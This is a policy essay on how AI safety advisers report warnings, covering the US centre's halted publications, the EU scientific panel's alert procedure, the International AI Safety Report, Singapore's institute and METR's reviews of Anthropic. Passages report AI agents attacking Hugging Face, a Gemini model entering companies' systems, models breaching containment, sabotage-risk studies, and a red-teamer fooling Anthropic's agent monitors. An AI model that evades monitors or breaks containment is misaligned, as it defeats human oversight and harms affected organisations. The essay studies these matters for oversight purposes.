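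*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) contains some of the gravest recent findings about American models. It describes the simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that the British institute also uses. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, whereas the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Four models already on public sale had completed the whole attack at least once, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer could not have done this so easily. The report did not name the American models that could carry out most of a serious cyberattack, and its headline finding was that a Chinese model was weaker.

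The difference in treatment could have an innocent explanation. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and test, so a public report on them discloses little. The centre gets early access to American models through voluntary agreements, and companies may cooperate less if it publishes the models' weaknesses. The British institute faces the same risk but has published results on Mythos by name.

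In August, Khanna complained that the centre had also reportedly left findings on propaganda and censorship out of its latest evaluations of Chinese models, although the AI Action Plan had called for them. The security argument doesn't explain this omission, because knowing that a chatbot repeats Communist Party talking points wouldn't help a hacker. The centre may have run out of staff or time, or somebody may have wanted to avoid annoying China. Khanna asked for an explanation by 1 September.

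### Secret from whom?

If the Journal's sources were right, the June instruction was suppression in the sense used here, because officials with authority over the centre blocked reports that it would otherwise have released. The executive order, by contrast, makes a whole class of results secret before anyone knows whether they are alarming. Under such a rule, testers can still write what they like, and the officials in charge can read all of it.

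Senior officials seem to have heard from the centre. That summer the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline for a time, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Fall had reportedly been told what the Anthropic model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. But Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle between the President's advisers, the Treasury Secretary, business leaders and others. If so, the centre saw the danger and could describe it to officials with the power to act, but those officials decided mostly on other grounds.

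Congress is worse placed, because at least two of its members seem to have learned about the halt from the press, even though Congress sets the centre's budget and would have to pass any law on testing. The first was Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, who wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on 26 June. Budd asked them to let the centre keep working alongside the NSA and "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He supported the administration's security aims and did not accuse anyone of hiding a danger. He argued that open findings help American researchers and companies, and that the centre's reports had steered businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. Budd had little to gain from the letter as a member of the President's party, which suggests that the worry went beyond the administration's usual opponents.

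Khanna was blunter, asking the Commerce Department to justify the changes of director, the deletion of the testing agreements and the halt. In November the White House still did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

Classifying a test score keeps it from companies and the public, including the software firms and hospitals that need to know what attackers will soon be able to do. British ministers used their institute's findings on Mythos to warn business leaders within days. American companies, such as banks, may have to rely on British government assessments of American models.

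There is still a serious case for secrecy. A detailed account of how testers got a model to attack a network would help criminals and show foreign governments which defences the NSA finds easy to break. But the centre can publish scores without methods, as it did in the Kimi K3 report. A rule that released scores for named models but withheld the methods would meet most of the security concern. The administration has not publicly explained why it needs more secrecy than that.

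### The unpublished testing framework

The administration has also kept most of the testing rules secret. It finished its voluntary framework for frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework had still not been released. Outsiders can't tell what a company agrees to when it takes part, or what happens if a model does badly.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. The group alleged that officials could use the framework to hide manipulation and corruption (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). It has not shown that officials did so, which would be hard to prove without the documents.

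The government responded quickly to the lawsuit, handing over 132 pages by 15 September. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, saw them and wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides also reached an agreement that month. Later in the autumn, however, Cairncross's office sent the group a letter declining to produce key documents. The Information saw the letter and reported on it in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, so this refusal, unlike the June halt, has a written record.

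Freedom of information requests worked better in Britain, where they led to the release of the report on Exercise Alice and a version of the ecosystem assessment. Those were finished studies of a danger, whereas the American request is for the procedure itself. Officials may fear that companies or foreign states would exploit the procedure if they knew its thresholds. That could justify redacting the thresholds, but it is a poor reason for hiding who receives the results.

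### Closer to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Reuters was relaying a report by The Information, which cited an unnamed White House official. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously "to avoid repercussions for current staffers", which is a small sign of fear among the staff. The two accounts may describe the same arrangement, and no one has publicly confirmed either.

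The White House official gave coordination as the reason for the move, saying that problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be nearer to where AI decisions were made. This is plausible, given how little the centre seems to have mattered when the White House dealt with Mythos. Singapore's officials give much the same reason for being in the Prime Minister's Office. Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

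The difficulty is that the supervisors would include Cairncross, who was reportedly among the officials who told the centre in June to stop publishing. An unnamed Commerce official also said that around April Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. If so, the June instruction came from one of the centre's own managers, and the new arrangement mostly formalised existing control. The centre's reports might now reach the President sooner but be published less often.

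Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has yet produced an example of an altered finding. The closest case is the missing results on Chinese censorship, which the industry had no obvious reason to want removed. Self-censorship is the likelier danger. Staff have seen one director dropped within days and another leave after three months, so they are likely to be careful about what they write without being told to, especially about a company the President likes.

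The centre also gained a new superior in practice when Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his "AI czar" in October, to coordinate the whole government's work on AI. Clayton's office closed the Strategic Futures Group in 2025, under his predecessor. He also leads the new Super Intelligence Force, which CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported after the President met the heads of the largest AI companies. Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

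### Ten million dollars a year

Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for 2026 and allocated $10 million of it, about 0.5%, to the centre, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of the House asked for full funding. The Associated Press puts this at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund, which brings the total to about $15 million, still about a sixth of what Britain spends. The British institute has more than three times the staff. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan.

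A small budget can prevent a unit from issuing warnings, even if nobody intends it to. When OpenAI and Anthropic described the testing of GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, they listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found and none from the American centre. The centre may have found some and kept them confidential, or it may have had too few people to look for them.

Several members of Congress want to establish the centre in law. The AI Security and Innovation Act would do that, raise the centre's funding to $20 million, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. A longer draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would authorise $100 million. It would also put the centre in charge of licensing private auditors of AI models, though companies could ignore the auditors' advice. Some members have discussed moving the centre to the energy, defence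 or state department, because the Commerce Department, which houses it now, exists to promote growth. Legal status would make the centre harder to abolish, but a law would also have to protect its right to publish, because in June officials reportedly stopped its reports while leaving the centre in place.

In the meantime the centre has kept writing guidance, which doesn't depend on secret results. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents take significant actions nobody told them to take. The last two practices are notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The newest publication, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

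The companies' safety promises are voluntary too. In September Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" as part of a safety pact, and by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to the Associated Press.

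## Advisers on AI outside ministerial control

The White House could reportedly stop the American centre's reports because the centre is part of the executive. Some advisers on AI are more independent of ministers. The EU has a panel of scientists with a legal right to issue warnings. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, chairs an international report that governments may comment on but not rewrite. Singapore put its AI safety institute in a university. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do, answers to no government. People who defend embedded units would expect all four to speak freely but know little.

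| | EU scientific panel | International AI Safety Report | Singapore's institute | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Commission, for tasks it requests | Britain, which supplies the secretariat | Singapore's government | Donations |
| Appointments | Commission | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | University | METR |
| Control of the text | Panel writes, Commission staff publish | Chair and writers | Researchers, often with government partners | METR, except for companies' secrets |
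| Evidence | Company documents, if the AI Office agrees to ask | Published research | Mostly open models | Whatever companies agree to show |
| Unwelcome warning | None in public | Yes, about AI but not about any government's policy | None known about its own government | Yes, about Anthropic |

### The EU's scientific panel

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the part of the EU's 2024 AI Act that covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Office is an embedded unit in the Commission's technology department, and about 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Since 2 August 2026 it has had legal powers to demand documents and test models, which the British institute lacks. A company risks a fine just for refusing an information request, according to a lawyer quoted by The Next Web. The Commission also has a reason to be cautious, because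 President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google in July.

The scientific panel is supposed to alert the AI Office when a model looks dangerous. The Act created the panel, so the Commission can't abolish it alone. But the Commission wrote the detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). The Commission appoints up to 60 experts to two-year terms and decides whether to renew those terms. It also appoints the chair, whom the panel recommends. The AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre run the secretariat.

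Members may not work for an AI company. The Commission can dismiss them for breaching the rules on independence or confidentiality, but not for giving unwelcome advice. They serve in a personal capacity and, unlike staff at the British institute, are free under the regulation to criticise EU policy in public, provided they don't disclose confidential information.

Members can also start work on their own initiative, which the British pandemic committees found hard to do when the health department filled their agendas. But the Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so an expert who prepares an unrequested alert receives only travel expenses. Most members have academic jobs and can afford this, but the arrangement still gives them no financial incentive to volunteer warnings.

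### How a qualified alert works

The panel's strongest tool is the "qualified alert", a formal warning about a particular model. The European Commission's *Article 90*, which reproduces that article of the Act, gives the grounds and contents of an alert, and the 2025 regulation adds the procedure:

1. Members suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules. The law presumes the latter if training the model took more than 10²⁵ calculations.
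2. They write down the facts, their reasons and a contact at the company.
3. A majority of all members, at least 31 of the present 60, votes for the alert.
4. The panel sends it to the AI Office through a secure channel.
5. The Office evaluates it within two weeks. If it asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel has supplied it.
6. The Office either uses its powers or closes the alert. It can demand information, test the model, or ask the company to reduce the risk, and in serious cases to withdraw the model. Before doing any of this it must inform the AI Board, on which national governments sit.

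The Office therefore has to consider an alert and reach a decision, but it does not have to act, because Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. If the Office closes an alert, the regulation does not require it to explain why, or even to tell the Board. This is odd, because the same regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses a panel request for company documents.

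It is also uncertain whether the panel's alerts would be published. The secretariat must publish the panel's "opinions or recommendations", except where this would reveal trade secrets or harm the "strategic interests of the Union". The regulation does not specify whether an alert counts as an opinion, so the panel could send an alert and the Office could close it two weeks later without anyone outside knowing.

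The rules on evidence make it harder to win a majority. To obtain a company's documents, the rapporteur (the panel member in charge of a task) needs the support of 20 members, a third of the panel. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If the documents arrive, only the rapporteur and two contributors may read them. The other 57 members would have to rely largely on their colleagues' account of the documents when voting on an alert, though an alert can also use public information. Members who start an alert on their own initiative may not have a rapporteur, since the Commission's side appoints one for each task.

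A hearing is a much easier route to publicity. If three members ask for one with outside witnesses, the chair can have the secretariat organise it, and the conclusions must go on a Commission website. A worried minority could use a hearing to air a danger even if it could not win 31 votes on it.

### Six months without a public alert

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the panel had issued an alert. The first missed opportunity was the Commission's fault. From August 2025 companies had duties under the Act that the Commission could not enforce for another year. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission meant to rely on the panel's alerts during that year, but it did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, ten months in (*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026). When Anthropic's Mythos appeared in April, nobody had the power to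 issue an alert about it. The Commission spent months asking for access to the model, and Anthropic agreed only in June.

The panel had held its first meeting by early August. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and in September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

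These incidents exposed a possible gap in the Act, which generally exempts testing that a company does before it releases a model. It was therefore unclear whether the Act covered the attack on Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) made this point, citing The New York Times, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt.

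On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. The European Commission lists the meeting's subjects as loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself. On the same day Virkkunen said publicly that the EU's existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Any panel member who disagreed would have contradicted the commissioner whose department supplies part of the panel's secretariat. An alert would have been the wrong way to express that disagreement, because alerts concern models and the problem was the law. A published opinion would fit better, but the panel does not appear to have published one on this question.

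The panel has had some influence by contributing questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, the Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. The account does not mention an alert.

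The panel may have been sensible not to issue an alert about those models, since the Office was already examining them. A harder test would be a model that the Commission preferred to leave alone, perhaps because a trade deal with Washington was at stake. So far the bluntest public criticism of the Commission's enforcement has come from outside the panel, from Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission President, who said it was "not on the level" he would like.

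In August the Office named Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its Lead Scientific Adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In early November the panel still listed him as a member. If the panel voted for an alert, he could end up advising the Office on whether to close it. The appointment may improve communication between the panel and the Office, but it makes the panel a little less independent of the office it is meant to alert.

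### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also sits on the EU panel, but he is better known for the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned at the request of the governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. The report's secretariat works inside the UK AI Security Institute, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute. A future British government could therefore severely weaken the report by withdrawing the staff.

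More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published on 3 February 2026. Governments comment through an advisory panel, to which 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations each nominated one person. Some nominees work for the state. Australia's was a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

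The nominees advise Bengio on the content but cannot insist on changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes their contribution as "technical feedback only" and states that the independent experts Bengio led had full discretion over the content.

Member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change approve its summary for policymakers line by line. This gives each government a chance to soften a sentence, but also makes it hard for them to disown the result. Bengio's writers don't need anyone's approval, so nominating an adviser doesn't commit a government to anything in the text.

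The 29 countries were Britain and the following:

- in Europe, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine;
- in Asia and the Pacific, Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea;
- in the Middle East, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates;
- in Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda;
- in the Americas, Brazil, Canada, Chile and Mexico.

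The United States backed the first edition, in 2025, but declined to back the second. The second edition still came out, and nothing suggests that the writers changed the text to win back American support. But most of the leading AI companies are American, so the report now lacks the backing of the government best able to act on it.

The experts said fairly bluntly that AI was improving faster than many specialists had expected, and that methods for managing the risks were getting better but were still insufficient. However, their report does not recommend policies, so they can describe a danger without judging any government's response, and China and Britain can both support a document of that kind.

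The report's evidence is also limited because its experts review existing research and don't test models, so they depend on what companies and institutes choose to publish. An annual report also ages quickly in this field. The 2026 edition came out two months before Mythos. Finland, Norway and 20 other countries have called for an international body to monitor AI safety. Such a body would improve on the report mainly if its members could make companies give it access to their models.

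### Singapore's university institute

In May 2024 Singapore's government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as the country's AI safety institute. The government had helped to found the centre in 2022 with S$50 million from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which both regulates and promotes the digital industry, and the National Research Foundation, a department of the Prime Minister's Office. The institute's researchers work for a university, but part of their funding came from the office that also runs the country's foresight unit.

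University researchers have more freedom to publish than the people who write Singapore's national scenarios, and outsiders can check some of their results. In 2025 the institute led counterparts from several other countries in testing two models in ten languages. They found that the models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in languages other than English. This finding is useful to a country with four official languages, and mildly embarrassing for the developers, Google and the French company Mistral. But both had already published their models' weights, so the institute didn't need their permission to run the tests.

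The institute is not known to have warned publicly that Singapore's AI policy was dangerous. It mostly does technical research, which seldom calls for such a statement, and the government has preferred voluntary guidance to binding rules on AI. Its position within a university probably makes it easier for staff to publish experiments. No dispute with the ministries that fund their research has become public, so it is unknown whether that position would protect them in one.

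### METR and Anthropic

METR is more independent of ministers than any of the others. It is funded mainly by donations and has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, although companies have given it free access to them. It chooses its own staff and writes its own reports. It has no legal right of access, so it relies entirely on companies' consent.

In October 2025 Anthropic nevertheless gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its Claude models might sabotage their users' work, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR also received an unredacted report on a later model (METR, March 2026). Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a trial of the same kind of outside scrutiny, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR said in that report that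 the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

According to METR (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher posed as a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, although monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost at once. That spring, the Commission was still asking Anthropic for access to Mythos.

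METR has used this access to disagree with Anthropic. In May 2026 it reviewed the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it. It also doubted a staff survey Anthropic had used, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR had found this in a 2025 experiment, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

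Anthropic planned to revise its report in response to some of the criticism. METR published one review of the original and another that accounted for the expected changes, with an appendix explaining the differences (METR, 2026). This let outsiders see how private discussion had altered the text, which is almost never possible with a government unit's drafts.

Anthropic published its next risk report in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe that AI had doubled its pace. It still rated the risk from automated research as "low". One blogger, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), thought Anthropic gave this rating with "noticeably less conviction" than before, because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

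The August report therefore covered the kind of acceleration that METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking in the spring. The review may have prompted this, but Benzinga also reported that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code Anthropic put into production, so the company could hardly have avoided the subject.

Readers have to take part of METR's work on trust. METR could read unredacted drafts, but outsiders who see only a redacted version can't judge whether the missing passages matter. METR's statements about redactions help, because readers at least learn whether METR, having seen the fuller text, thought the cuts were important.

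METR does not report to a minister, but in its November letter to the Prime Minister, the British institute cited METR's estimate of how quickly models were improving.

METR faces pressures of its own. Donors who worry about AI may prefer alarming results, although its experiment with programmers did not produce one. Its staff have skills that AI companies will pay a lot for. The larger risk is that a company tired of criticism will stop giving METR access.

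### Whose permission counts

METR's record suggests that an adviser can move away from ministers without losing access. Companies hold most of the evidence about frontier models, so an adviser needs either their consent or a law that compels them to share it. METR has their consent, while the EU panel shares in a legal power to compel them, which it must use through the AI Office.

A company can show a trusted visitor more than any law would require, including its monitoring software and its staff's working habits, but then decide what the visitor may publish, whereas a regulator can insist on documents the company would rather withhold but may not know which ones to ask for. METR's staff learned what to look for by being on site. At least one panel member, Hjalmar Wijk, has worked at METR, and Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, another evaluator that tests companies' models. Their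 experience would help the panel ask good questions, though their organisations' need for access could make them reluctant to offend a company.

In November, three European campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties in the EU AI Act rest on what companies declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They asked for the EU to have the capacity to verify those claims and for the Commission to use its full powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

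The panel would do well to start with the unredacted versions of companies' risk reports. A rapporteur with the support of 20 panel members could ask the AI Office to demand them. Only three experts, all bound to secrecy, would read them, so there would be little danger of helping a rival. Wijk would probably have to stand aside if METR had reviewed the report. The Office might refuse because the panel could do its work without them, but it would have to give the panel its reasons.
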